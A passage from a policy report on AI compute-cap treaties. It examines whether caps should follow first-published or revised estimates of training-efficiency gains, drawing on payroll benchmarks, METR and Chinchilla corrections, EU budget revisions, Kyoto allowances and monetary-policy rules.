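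Late data can change a figure even if nobody made a mistake. In AI, data arrive late mainly because developers publish late or omit details. If developers disclosed the missing details of the models that Ho and colleagues had to exclude, the estimate would probably change.

Benchmarking replaces an estimate from a sample with a nearly complete count. The American jobs figures come from a monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026). Employers covered by unemployment insurance must also report employment and wages to their state every quarter. These tax records cover about 97 per cent of the jobs the survey is meant to measure.

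The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the agency combines the survey with the tax records. Once a year, it replaces the survey's estimate for March with the count from the tax records, and adds the 3 per cent of jobs they don't cover from other sources. It then adjusts the eleven months before that March, assuming that the error built up at a steady rate. The count for March 2024 was 598,000 below the survey's estimate, so the figure for September 2023, halfway between two benchmarks, came down by about half as much. For the nine months after March, the bureau keeps the survey's monthly changes but applies them to the new level.

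| March of | Revision to total jobs | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +506,000 | +0.3 |
| 2023 | −187,000 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | −598,000 | −0.4 |
| 2025 | −862,000 | −0.5 |
| 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 | −0.1 |

The figure for 2025 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), which gives an average of 0.2 per cent, ignoring sign, for the previous ten years. The benchmark can itself be revised. In September 2025 the bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) had put the same revision at −911,000. The figure for 2026 is from the preliminary benchmark of August 2026, and the official series will not change until the final one, due in February 2027. The small total also includes larger errors that cancel out. The survey had about 155,000 jobs too many in retail and 135,000 too few in transport and warehousing.

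Even the tax records contain mistakes. In early 2022, some employers who provide services for elderly and disabled people reported incorrectly, and the bureau substituted its own estimate, which was about 83,000 jobs higher. The bureau describes a benchmark revision as the difference between two independent counts, each with its own errors.

Nothing like these tax records exists for training efficiency. The reports on training runs that the MIRI draft requires would be a partial equivalent. But efficiency can't be counted the way jobs can, so even with a complete list of runs, the authority would have to estimate how much compute each new method saved. It would also have to decide how to treat the months between benchmarks. If it copied the American practice, it would revise the cap for month 18 by assuming that its error had grown steadily, without any new evidence about that month.

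The revisions also differ in scale. The largest payroll benchmark revision since at least 2014 is half a per cent, and the example run, with 4 per cent to spare, would stay within the cap after an error of that size. The corrected estimate from Ho and colleagues cut the cap by more than half.

### Changed methods and corrected errors

When statisticians change a method or definition, the old figure may have been correct under the old one. In its 2024 benchmark, the Bureau of Labor Statistics moved about 50,000 jobs from computer manufacturing to the category for companies' managing offices and revised both series back to January 2005, though nobody had gained or lost a job. Similarly, if an authority that had counted only pre-training progress began to include gains from later training, A would rise because the definition had changed, but this change would affect what developers are allowed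 to do.

METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, has recently made both a change of method and a correction. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a system is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. This measures capability, not training efficiency, but the statistical problems are similar. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this considerably narrowed the uncertainty about recent models. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

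The correction came on 3 March. For each AI model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))
```

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. METR's software fitted h and β to the results but mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50 per cent near the longest tasks in the data, where a curve that is too shallow overstates the horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones. The correction therefore changed the apparent rate of progress as well as the individual figures.

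METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists this correction under "Updates", between entries for newly measured models. In this report's terms, the new measurements are updates and the correction is a revision, and a treaty authority would need to list the two separately.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the fix a "modelling error correction", which seems right, since METR saw no good reason for the penalty. But an error can be hard to distinguish from a poor choice of method. METR also tried about a dozen other curves and found that a version with the same slope for every model predicted unseen results best. Adopting that version would be a change of method. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent, a larger change than the mistake caused. An authority in METR's position would have some freedom to call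 a correction an improvement, and would be tempted to if errors had worse legal consequences than improvements did.

An older case shows how long an error can last in a prominent result. Hoffmann's 2022 paper, often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, is the source of the scaling law that Ho and colleagues adapted. Hoffmann's team used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Two implied about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The third, which fitted the scaling law directly, implied about 70.

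Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the third method. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper, reading each training run's size from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Five runs with very little text for their size fitted badly, and the researchers left them out of the main fit. The remaining 240 gave quite different constants:

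```
original:      L = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849
re-estimated:  L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658
```

The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues had also noticed that the original confidence intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before finding the best constants because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. The team had also rounded the exponent on D from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the main text, which by itself overstates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical training set.

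The error survived for about two years in a widely used paper until outsiders found it. The practical advice held up, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms. But the matter may not be entirely closed, because *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Czech and others on systematic biases in the second of Hoffmann's methods. Besiroglu and colleagues had treated agreement with that method as evidence for their correction, though they had plenty of other evidence.

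The mistake does not affect the 8-month doubling time, because Ho and colleagues fitted their own constants. If a treaty had used Hoffmann's constants, the re-estimation would have counted as a revision of the official figure only once the authority adopted it.

### News and noise

Knowing the cause of a revision does not settle whether the authority could have seen it coming. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, put this question to the official estimates of US gross national product (GNP), the total output of a country's residents. They compared two extreme possibilities:

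```
noise:  first figure = final figure + error      (error unrelated to the final figure)
news:   final figure = first figure + surprise   (surprise unrelated to the first figure)
```

If revisions are noise, they are partly predictable, because an unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error and will tend to come down. The direction of a revision can't be predicted if revisions are news, since the first figure was already the best estimate from the information available.

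Revisions that remove noise are correlated with the first figures, which vary more than the final ones because they contain an extra error. If revisions instead add news, they are correlated with the final figures, and the first figures vary less because they leave out later information that couldn't be predicted.

Mankiw and Shapiro studied five successive estimates of growth for each of 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. The earliest came out 15 days before the quarter ended, and the last dated from February 1985. The results mostly pointed to news. The standard deviation of growth in current dollars rose from 4.0 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 5.7 in the last. No revision had a statistically significant correlation with an earlier estimate, while several had clear correlations with later ones. Interest rates and share prices did not help predict revisions either.

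The one exception was a small revision between 45 and 75 days after the quarter, which tended to be upward. The results were also less decisive for inflation-adjusted growth, and Mankiw and Shapiro warn that their small sample limits what their tests can detect. They did not include changes of definition.

Revisions that reflect new information can still be large. When the estimate made 15 days after a quarter showed zero real growth, there was an 18 per cent chance that the final figure would exceed 2 per cent a year.

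Earlier work by the same two economists and David Runkle had found the opposite for the US money supply, where revisions looked like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest a reason for the difference. The staff who estimate GNP meet to adjust the figures by judgement before releasing them. The Federal Reserve may be reluctant to use such judgement because it controls the money supply as well as estimating it. A treaty body that both estimated A and enforced the cap would be in the same position, and might well prefer a mechanical estimate that nobody could accuse it of manipulating, even if that made its revisions more predictable.

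The payroll benchmarks are harder to classify. According to NDTV Profit's *US Job Growth Marked Down 79,000 In Preliminary Estimate*, preliminary benchmarks have lowered the figures in seven of the past eight years. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, at least seven of eight would be downward only about one time in 28, which hints that the revisions are predictable and so count as noise. But economists in a Bloomberg survey expected an upward revision of 183,000 in 2026, and the actual revision was 79,000 downward. A forecast based on the pattern would have been more accurate than theirs that year, though eight years are too few to establish the pattern.

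There are far too few vintages of training-efficiency estimates to run the test. Ho and colleagues have published two, each with a single average rate, which gives only one revision, and a correlation can't be calculated from one revision. The estimates from Gundlach, Scher and others can't serve as additional vintages because they measure different things. An authority that published A every quarter would need seven years to match Mankiw and Shapiro's 28 quarters, and perhaps two more for the last figures to settle. With an 8-month doubling time, the cap would by then have fallen more than ten-thousandfold.

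Some revisions may still be predictable, because researchers already know that pre-training estimates miss later gains and that estimates from small models may not hold for large runs. If an authority ignored these problems, it could hardly call the resulting revision news. The preferred doubling time from Ho and colleagues fell mainly because of corrected data, which is noise by Mankiw and Shapiro's description, but readers could not have predicted from the preprint which way the figure would move.

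### A technique used in secret

Suppose in month 20 a developer finds a technique that halves the FLOP needed for a given performance, and keeps it secret. In month 24 the authority, still using A = 8, approves the example run. In month 30 the developer publishes the technique, and the authority works out that the best methods in use in month 24 were twice as efficient as it had thought, so its new figure for that month is 16, which would put the cap at 6.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

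If A stands for the best methods anyone was using, this is a revision caused by late data. Efficiency rose in month 20, before the approval, and publication changed only what the authority knew. Similarly, if an employer hires someone in March but reports it in June, the job was still added in March.

If A instead stands for the best publicly known methods, the figure of 8 was correct for month 24, and the change after publication in month 30 is an update, because publication makes the technique available to everyone else. This definition has some appeal, since outsiders could check the figure and most developers can use only the methods they know about. But it would let the developer with the secret technique train a model well above the ceiling while staying under the cap. If the ceiling is meant to limit capability, the first definition fits that purpose better, and the new figure is a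 revision.

The usual data would suggest the opposite. Ho and colleagues date each model by its publication, so their method would show the improvement from month 30 onwards. An authority that relied on such data would record an update and, unless it changed the dates itself, would never learn that its figure for month 24 had been too low.

The revised figure can be accurate for one approved run and too high for another, because the formula applies one value of A to every developer. For the example run, it gives 1.92 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether or not the developer had the technique. If the developer did not have it, the model is no more capable than the authority expected, and its true effective compute is still 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer was the one with the secret technique, the true figure is 1.92 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the ceiling, and the developer had reason to know that.

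The authority may also have known about the technique before the public did. If the developer had used it in month 20 in a run that it had to declare, as under the MIRI draft, the authority already had the code on file when it approved the example run in month 24. The new figure would still be a revision, but it would be caused by the authority's error rather than by late data.

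## Whether the cap should follow first-published or revised figures

After a revision, the authority has at least two figures for the same month, and the treaty has to specify which one sets the cap. Under a frozen vintage, the figure published on a set date applies permanently. Under running revision, the latest figure applies, however old the month. A revision window is a compromise that allows the figure for a month to change until a closing date, when it becomes final.

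The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let A(m, p) be the efficiency gain for month m as the authority published it in month p:

```
frozen vintage:    cap for month m = ceiling / A(m, m)
running revision:  cap for month m = ceiling / A(m, today)
revision window:   cap for month m = ceiling / A(m, closing date)
```

Until the closing date, a revision window works just like running revision.

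Suppose the authority estimates A for month 24 at 8 when it approves the example run, then revises the estimate to 9 in month 30 and 12 in month 48. With a frozen vintage, the cap for month 24 stays at 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is within it. With a twelve-month window, the figure of 9 becomes final in month 36, and the run is 8 per cent over the cap. With running revision, the cap for month 24 has fallen to 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP by month 48, and the run is 44 per cent over. The treaty would need a separate rule to decide whether the developer then loses its approval.

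Governments already run large systems on each of these rules, or something close to them.

### American tax brackets

The United States raises its income-tax brackets each year so that inflation alone does not push people into higher rates. ThinkAdvisor's *How are taxes indexed* (2024) says the calculation compares average consumer prices over the twelve months to 31 August with their level in a reference year. Until 2018 the tax authorities used the standard consumer price index. A 2017 law replaced it with the chained index, which accounts for people buying more of whatever has become relatively cheaper.

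The government revises the chained consumer price index but not the standard one. The final chained values require data on what people actually bought, which arrive late, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the first values with a simpler formula. It has since changed that formula to bring the first values closer to the final ones. Nine years before Congress changed the law, the Congressional Research Service (2008) pointed out that anyone who tied payments to the chained index would have to wait for the final value or rely on one that might change. At the time, the index went through two revisions, and the final value could take as long as two years.

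Congress chose not to wait for final figures when adjusting tax brackets. For each year's brackets, the Internal Revenue Code uses the latest values published as of the day the bureau first releases its index for the preceding August, and later revisions don't change that year's brackets. This is a frozen vintage, but the twelve monthly values in the average may not have been revised equally. The August value is a first estimate, while the bureau may already have revised the value for the previous autumn.

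The next year's brackets do take account of the revisions. The tax authorities recalculate the whole rise in prices since the reference year, using the latest version of the index, rather than adding a year's inflation to last year's brackets. If the bureau has since found that prices were lower than it first reported, the new brackets reflect that, and the mistake has lasted one year.

Freezing also does little harm here. The Congressional Research Service found that annual inflation was usually 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points lower on the final chained index than on the standard one, though the gap reached 0.8 points in 2000. Revisions within the chained index are presumably smaller than the gap between the two indexes. A taxpayer would hardly notice an error of that size, but a revised doubling time can cut a compute cap in half.

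### The European Union's bill to Britain

European Union (EU) member states pay into the common budget largely according to their gross national income (GNI), which statisticians keep revising. Wired-Gov's *Revision of Member States' GNI Contribution* (2014) reproduces an explanation of the process by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Each May, the Commission and the states agree on an estimate of each state's GNI for the coming year. Each autumn, they compare the estimates for the latest and earlier years with newer data and adjust the contributions. The budget gains nothing overall, because the adjustments only change how the states share the burden (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014).

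Formally, this is a revision window. According to Parltrack's summary of the current rules, a state's income for a given year can change until 30 November of the fourth year after it. But a reservation, meaning an unresolved query about a state's figures, can keep a year open for longer, and many reservations had accumulated by 2014. When the states and Eurostat cleared them, the recalculation went back to 2002 for most states and to 1995 for one, so the window had in effect become running revision for those years.

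The European Commission's *Information note for Member States on VAT and GNI balances* (2014) gave provisional amounts on 17 October, for payment on the first working day of December. These are the largest, in millions of euros:

| State | Balance owed for 1995–2013 | Offset through the 2014 budget | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +3,616.5 | −1,491.2 | +2,125.3 |
| Netherlands | +1,103.4 | −460.7 | +642.7 |
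| Italy | +1,502.3 | −1,162.2 | +340.1 |
| Germany | +1,359.0 | −2,138.2 | −779.2 |
| France | +562.3 | −1,578.6 | −1,016.3 |

Germany and France owed money for past years but got back more than they owed, because the Commission returned the total to the states in proportion to their size, and other states had owed more relative to their size. A state therefore could not have calculated its bill from its own revisions alone.

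Britain's net bill was £1.7 billion, due at six weeks' notice. HM Treasury's *European Union Finances 2015* (2015) puts the country's whole net contribution for 2014 at £9.8 billion, so the bill was about a sixth of that. The prime minister, David Cameron, said he would not pay on 1 December. Núñez Ferrer and Gros replied that the bill followed from rules that all the states had agreed.

At a meeting of finance ministers on 7 November, the states agreed to let Britain pay later without interest. The chancellor, George Osborne, then told the House of Commons that the country would pay £850 million instead of £1.7 billion, as Hansard's *EU Budget (Surcharge) Debate* (2014) records. The demand was still £1.7 billion, but Britain's rebate, a partial refund of its contributions that dates from 1984, rose with those contributions and covered the difference.

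The House of Commons Treasury Committee (2015) concluded that published information did not support Osborne's claim to have halved the bill, because EU law already set out how to recalculate the rebate after a revision. In his evidence, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Revisions to the UK's EU Budget Contribution* (2014), Osborne had maintained that nobody could be sure the rebate would apply to revisions so large and so old, and that the Commission confirmed the amount only on the eve of the ministers' meeting. The committee's argument is stronger for recent years. But it also found a gap in the rules, which appeared to require adjustments to the rebate only four years back, even though the contributions themselves could be revised back to 1995. A treaty that used the same efficiency estimate for several purposes, such as a cap and a reporting threshold, could create the same problem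 if it closed the figures to revision on different dates.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 1377/2014* (2014) made the delay permanent law. A state may postpone payment until the following September if its adjustment exceeds two months' worth of its regular national contributions, or if all states' adjustments together exceed half a month's worth. The Council adopted the regulation on 18 December and applied it to payments due at the start of that month, which seven states had not made. The European Parliament objected that letting states choose when to pay set a precedent that could harm the budget's credibility. The states changed only the payment date and kept the revised figures, so the data rule stayed in place despite a serious political dispute.

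The EU also made new definitions wait for the member states' consent, although it applied corrected data to their bills at once. National statisticians were moving to a new accounting standard in 2014, but the Commission said that this would not affect contributions until a new decision on the budget's funding took effect, probably in 2016. A compute treaty could likewise let the authority correct the dates and sizes of past training runs by itself, but require the states' agreement before it began to count gains from the later stages of training.

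Unlike a revision to a compute cap, a budget revision moves money between states, so for every state that loses, another gains and wants the correction to go ahead. In 2014, France and Germany were due almost €1.8 billion between them. Revising A moves the cap for every developer in the same direction, and nobody receives a refund. Developers with runs still to come would all have reason to oppose a higher A. The only support might come from governments worried about the ceiling, or from firms that had already finished training and wanted to hold rivals back.

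### Kyoto allowances

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty of 1997, gave each industrialised state an emission allowance for the years 2008 to 2012. The allowance was a multiple of an estimate:

```
allowance = percentage in the treaty × base-year emissions × 5 years
```

The base year was usually 1990, and nobody had directly measured every state's emissions that year. In a 2005 decision published by the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention to which the Protocol belongs, the parties settled how to turn each state's estimated emissions into a fixed allowance. Each state had to submit its emissions record for every year since the base year, and its own calculation of the allowance, by the start of 2007 or a year after joining. Expert reviewers then checked the record and could require adjustments. Once the parties had resolved any questions, the secretariat entered the allowance in a database,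 after which it "shall remain fixed for the commitment period".

This revision window closes when the review is complete, not on a fixed date, so a slow review keeps it open. The parties partly protected themselves against delay by letting a state begin trading allowances sixteen months after submitting its report, unless the enforcement branch of the Protocol's compliance committee had found a problem.

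Only the allowance was fixed. At the end of the period, reviewers compared it with the state's emissions for 2008 to 2012 as reported and reviewed by then, and those figures could still change. Suppose a state has base-year emissions of 100 and a target of 92 per cent, which gives it an allowance of 460 over five years. It emits 91 a year, or 455 in all, and complies. Then a better method shows that it has always emitted 5 per cent more than it thought, including in the base year. If reviewers accept the new method, its emissions for the period rise to 478 but its allowance stays at 460, so it no longer complies. If they recalculated both, the allowance would be 483 and the state would still comply.

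The same thing could happen to a compute cap if the authority froze A but later changed how it counted the FLOP in a run, for instance by adopting Aguirre's broader counting rule. A treaty that freezes one of the two numbers must also freeze the definitions used to calculate the other.

Kyoto's global warming potentials are a closer counterpart to A. They convert a tonne of methane or another gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, much as A converts raw FLOP into effective compute. Scientists revise these factors, but Article 5 of the Protocol lets the parties adopt new ones only for commitment periods that they agree on afterwards. A state could therefore plan for a whole period with factors it knew were out of date, and the next period would use better ones.

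The treaty's main obligation relied on a fixed number, but a safeguard attached to it changed with the latest data. To stop states from selling allowances they would later need, the parties made each state keep a reserve equal to 90 per cent of its allowance or five times its most recently reviewed annual emissions, whichever was lower. A state whose reserve fell short after a new calculation had 30 days to fill it.

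When fixed allowances proved too generous, states had to negotiate new rules to limit the damage. Russia and some other states ended the first period with large surpluses, though not because anyone had revised the data. According to Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, the parties meeting at Doha in 2012 did not recalculate the old allowances. They let states carry the surplus into the second period, but limited its use and barred states without a new target from selling theirs to states that had one. They also restricted the new allowances to prevent another surplus from building up.

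### Correcting the past level and the future rate

A revised doubling time contains two separate pieces of information, about how efficient training methods already are and about how fast they will improve from now on. After month 24, the cap depends on both:

```
cap in month t = ceiling / (A₂₄ × 2^((t − 24) / d))
```

A₂₄ is the efficiency gain up to month 24, and d is the doubling time afterwards. Suppose that in month 24 the authority revises its doubling time from 8 months to 6. If methods had been improving at the faster rate since the base date, A₂₄ was 16 and not 8. The authority can correct either number, both or neither:

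| Correction in month 24 | Cap in month 24 (FLOP) | Cap in month 48 | Cap in month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 1.56 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Future rate only | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²² | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Past level only | 6.25 × 10²³ | 7.8 × 10²² | 9.8 × 10²¹ |
| Both | 6.25 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

Without any correction, the error grows, so a developer could lawfully train a model with four times the ceiling in effective compute by month 48 and eight times by month 72. Correcting only the future rate stops the growth but leaves every later cap twice as high as it should be, or six months behind schedule, for as long as the treaty lasts.

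Correcting only the rate and correcting only the level happen to give the same cap in month 48, but two years later one cap is twice the other. An official who compared the two policies only in month 48 would mistakenly think them equivalent.

Correcting the rate alone is politically attractive because the cap stays at 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of the revision, and the example run is still within it. Correcting the level immediately halves the cap, which puts the example run 92 per cent over it. An authority under pressure could announce that it had fully accepted the new doubling time and still leave half of the error uncorrected.

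Correcting only the rate is sometimes right, though, because progress may have sped up only recently, which would leave A₂₄ at 8. Corrected records of old training runs, like those behind the change from 8.4 to 6.1 months in the work of Ho and colleagues, help show whether the old estimate was wrong, while an unusual run of efficient new models in the last few months tells the authority more about the present rate. The authority may be unable to tell an old error from a recent acceleration, since the statistical test for faster progress mentioned earlier gave a false alarm in more than a third of simulations. It might then have to make only part of the correction to the level and explain why it chose that amount.

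Whether an error persists also depends on how the authority calculates each new cap. If it lowers last month's cap at the current rate, any error in the level carries over to the next cap. It could instead recalculate from the base date each time, using all the data it then has, as the American tax authorities do with prices. The cap for month 48 would then be 3.9 × 10²² FLOP even if the cap for month 24 is never revised. So a treaty can freeze each cap when it is published and still correct for past errors in all later caps.

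### Orphanides on rules and the data of the day

Economists have argued for decades about formulas that turn uncertain estimates into policy. John Taylor proposed one of the best known in 1993, for the short-term interest rate that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, controls:

```
interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap
```

All terms in the formula are in per cent. The output gap is how far the economy's production is above or below the level it can sustain. Statisticians revise their production figures, and economists revise their estimates of the sustainable level. If officials first put the gap at −4 and later revise it to zero, the formula's recommendation for that quarter rises by two percentage points.

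In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, the economist Orphanides (2001) examined how much data revisions change the recommendations of Taylor's formula. Most studies had tested the formula on revised data, which no official could have used at the time. Orphanides recalculated the recommendations from the estimates and forecasts that the Federal Reserve had in each quarter. These recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised data, and the recommendation for a given quarter was still changing substantially a year later.

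The revised data also gave a false picture of what the Federal Reserve had been doing. Economists often infer how a central bank makes decisions by fitting a formula to its past ones. Orphanides did this for 1987 to 1992 with the data available at the time and found that simple formulas based on forecasts described the decisions better than formulas like Taylor's, a pattern largely hidden in the revised data.

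His later work extended the argument to the high inflation of the 1970s. A common explanation was that the Federal Reserve had responded too weakly to expected inflation before Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979. *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) used data from the time and found that policy was broadly similar before and after 1979, with a strong response to forecast inflation in both periods. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) calculated what Taylor's formula would have recommended during the 1970s from the figures published at the time. The results were not very different from what the Federal Reserve actually did, so officials could have followed the formula and still had the inflation.

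A treaty's designers may want to test whether their compute cap formula would have held effective compute constant over the past ten years. If they use today's estimate of A for each past year, the formula will look better than it would have performed, because an authority in 2018 would not have had today's estimate. They would need the estimates published at the time, and for training efficiency hardly any exist. An inquiry into the authority's conduct should also use the figures in print on the day of the approval, because an approval that looks reckless under a revised A may have been correct on those figures.

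The 1970s episode shows the risk of freezing figures, since a formula can stay wrong for years if the estimate behind it keeps erring in the same direction. But it does not show that officials should drop formulas. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, compared actual interest rates in nine countries with the rates that several formulas would have produced, again using data available at the time. Policy closer to a formula was associated with greater economic stability, mainly through steadier inflation. This is only an association, and calm times may make a formula easier to follow.

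Central banks also follow a data rule, though they seldom call it one. At each meeting, officials choose a new interest rate using the latest figures for both the past and the present, but they do not change last year's rate. This is very close to recalculating every cap from the base date and then freezing it.

### Arguments for freezing and for revising

The main reason to base the cap on first-published figures is predictability. A developer who sized a run to fit the published cap could be sure that the limit for that month would never change. If the cap followed revised figures, the limit for month 24 could change in month 48, long after the developer had released the model. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that a price index without revisions is attractive for automatic adjustments.

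Freezing helps less with planning than this suggests. In month 24, a developer who intends to start training in month 36 wants to know the cap for month 36, which under every data rule depends on an estimate that nobody has published yet. Freezing adds certainty only after the authority publishes that figure, and a rule that protects approvals could provide some of the same certainty.

Frozen figures should also cause fewer disputes, since nobody gains by challenging an old number. The British case supports this up to a point. The Treasury had known since May 2014 that revisions could reach back to 1995, and the calculation was mechanical, yet the finance ministers of 28 countries still had to deal with the matter. But people who can't contest a figure afterwards will try harder to influence it beforehand. Fixing the Kyoto allowances required expert reviewers and an enforcement body, and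 an efficiency estimate would attract at least as much lobbying because it depends so heavily on judgement.

Making the first figure permanent also rewards withholding data. According to the Commission, some EU states had reported national incomes that were consistently too low. If the first figures had been final, those states would have kept the money they saved at the other states' expense. In a compute treaty, a developer with an unpublished technique benefits from a low A, and would only have to hide the technique until the authority fixes the figure. With a revision window, it would at least have to keep the secret for longer. Penalties for concealment might work better, but the authority would have to prove that the developer had a duty to disclose.

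People who favour revised figures can point out that the treaty exists to enforce the ceiling. If A was really 16 in month 24, the example run used almost twice the effective compute that the states meant to allow, whatever figure had been published. Economists might answer that errors in first estimates tend to average out if revisions are news in Mankiw and Shapiro's sense. That answer works well for taxes, where a slightly generous year offsets a slightly harsh one, but poorly for a limit on dangerous systems, because holding one developer needlessly far below the ceiling does nothing to offset another that goes far above it.

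The problem with running revision is that lowering an old cap achieves little by itself, because nobody can return the FLOP used in a finished run. The EU, by contrast, can move the money when it revises a contribution for 1995. The authority can still use a revised figure for month 24 to identify existing models that may be more capable than it expected and deserve another look, but the figure doesn't have to become the legal cap for that month.

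The latest figure is not always the best one either. Kozicki (2004) notes in *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy* that even the newest data remain uncertain. The newer doubling time of 6.1 months from Ho and colleagues fits badly with their own direct comparisons of models. Under running revision, the cap for month 24 would still have been based on that figure and might later have had to rise again. Raising the cap would also bring complaints, because a developer that the authority had refused in month 24 could show that it should have been allowed to train.

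It seems best to recalculate each future cap from the base date with the latest data, correcting the past level as well as the rate. This removes the main objection to freezing, that an early mistake would affect every later cap. For past months, the remaining choice is between freezing the cap at once and first allowing a short period to add late data and fix plain errors.

The EU's four years would be too long for that window. With an 8-month doubling time, the cap falls 64-fold in four years, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish the example run in weeks. Twelve months is more plausible, but it would miss some serious mistakes. METR corrected its January figures in March, but outsiders took about two years to find the error in Hoffmann's scaling law. The authority could keep a month's figure open past the closing date if somebody had formally queried it. The EU has such an exception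 for reservations, which is why Britain received a bill in 2014 for contributions going back to 1995.

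## Setting a cap with a margin for later revision

An authority can set a lower cap at the start so that a later revision puts fewer approved runs over the limit. To leave this margin, it would calculate the cap from a cautious point in the range of estimated doubling times instead of the middle. Developers would then get less compute, perhaps far less, than the best estimate would allow.

### From a range to a cap

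The preferred equation in the NeurIPS version of the study by Ho and colleagues gives a doubling time of 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months from resampled data. With the example's ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, these figures give three possible caps after 24 months:

```
central figure:  10²⁵ / 2^(24 / 6.1)  = 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP
fast end:        10²⁵ / 2^(24 / 3.3)  = 6.5 × 10²² FLOP
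slow end:        10²⁵ / 2^(24 / 11.3) = 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
```

If the authority sets the cap using the central estimate of the doubling time, any later reduction in that estimate will put a run that used its full allowance over the cap. If it uses the fast end of the range, such a run stays within the cap unless the central estimate falls below 3.3 months, but developers are permitted only a tenth as much compute.

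The authority can decide what chance it will accept that efficiency has grown faster than it assumed, then take the matching doubling time from the distribution. That doubling time can fall between the middle and the fast end. A 90 per cent interval leaves 5 per cent on each side, so a cap based on the fast end accepts a 5 per cent chance.

| Accepted chance of faster progress | Doubling time used | Cap in month 24 (FLOP) |
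|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.1 months | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| 25% | 4.7 months | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| 10% | 3.8 months | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 5% | 3.3 months | 6.5 × 10²² |
| 2.5% | 2.4 months | 9.8 × 10²¹ |

The doubling times for 25 and 10 per cent are interpolated from a bell curve fitted to the logarithm of the doubling time. The curve matches the median and both ends of the interval almost exactly. The last row uses the 95 per cent interval from Ho and colleagues. Accepting a 25 per cent chance instead of 50 only about halves the cap, but going from 5 per cent to 2.5 lowers it nearly sevenfold, to just below the size at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval.

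The margin also becomes more restrictive over time. The fast-end cap is about a third of the central one after 12 months, a tenth after 24 and a hundredth after 48. A treaty that kept the same percentile and never remeasured efficiency would become much stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

Only one real revision is available to test the idea. The fast end of the preprint's 95 per cent interval was 4.5 months, which gives a cautious cap of 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Ho and colleagues later cut their central figure from 8.4 months to 6.1, which lowered the central cap to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A run approved under the cautious cap would still have been well within that limit. But the fast end also moved, from 4.5 months to 2.4, and the cautious cap recalculated from it is about 25 times smaller than that run.

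A margin protects approvals only if the treaty has two caps. The authority would use the cautious cap to decide whether to approve a run, and the central cap to decide whether a revision has put an approved run over the limit. If it used the latest cautious cap for both decisions, a revision that widened the interval could put an approved run over the limit even if the central estimate had not changed.

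The percentages also cover only the uncertainty within one equation fitted to one dataset. They don't account for the possibility that the authority will later change its method. If it adopted the 20-fold yearly gain that Scher forecast, even a run at the old fast-end cap would be 2.6 times too large.

### Catch limits in American fisheries

American fisheries managers already set limits this way. They cannot count the fish, so they estimate the size of each stock, work out how much fishermen could catch without overfishing it, and usually set the legal limit below that amount. Regional councils recommend the limits to the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which puts them into force.

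The federal guidelines in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, define three quantities:

```
annual catch limit  ≤  acceptable biological catch  ≤  overfishing limit
```

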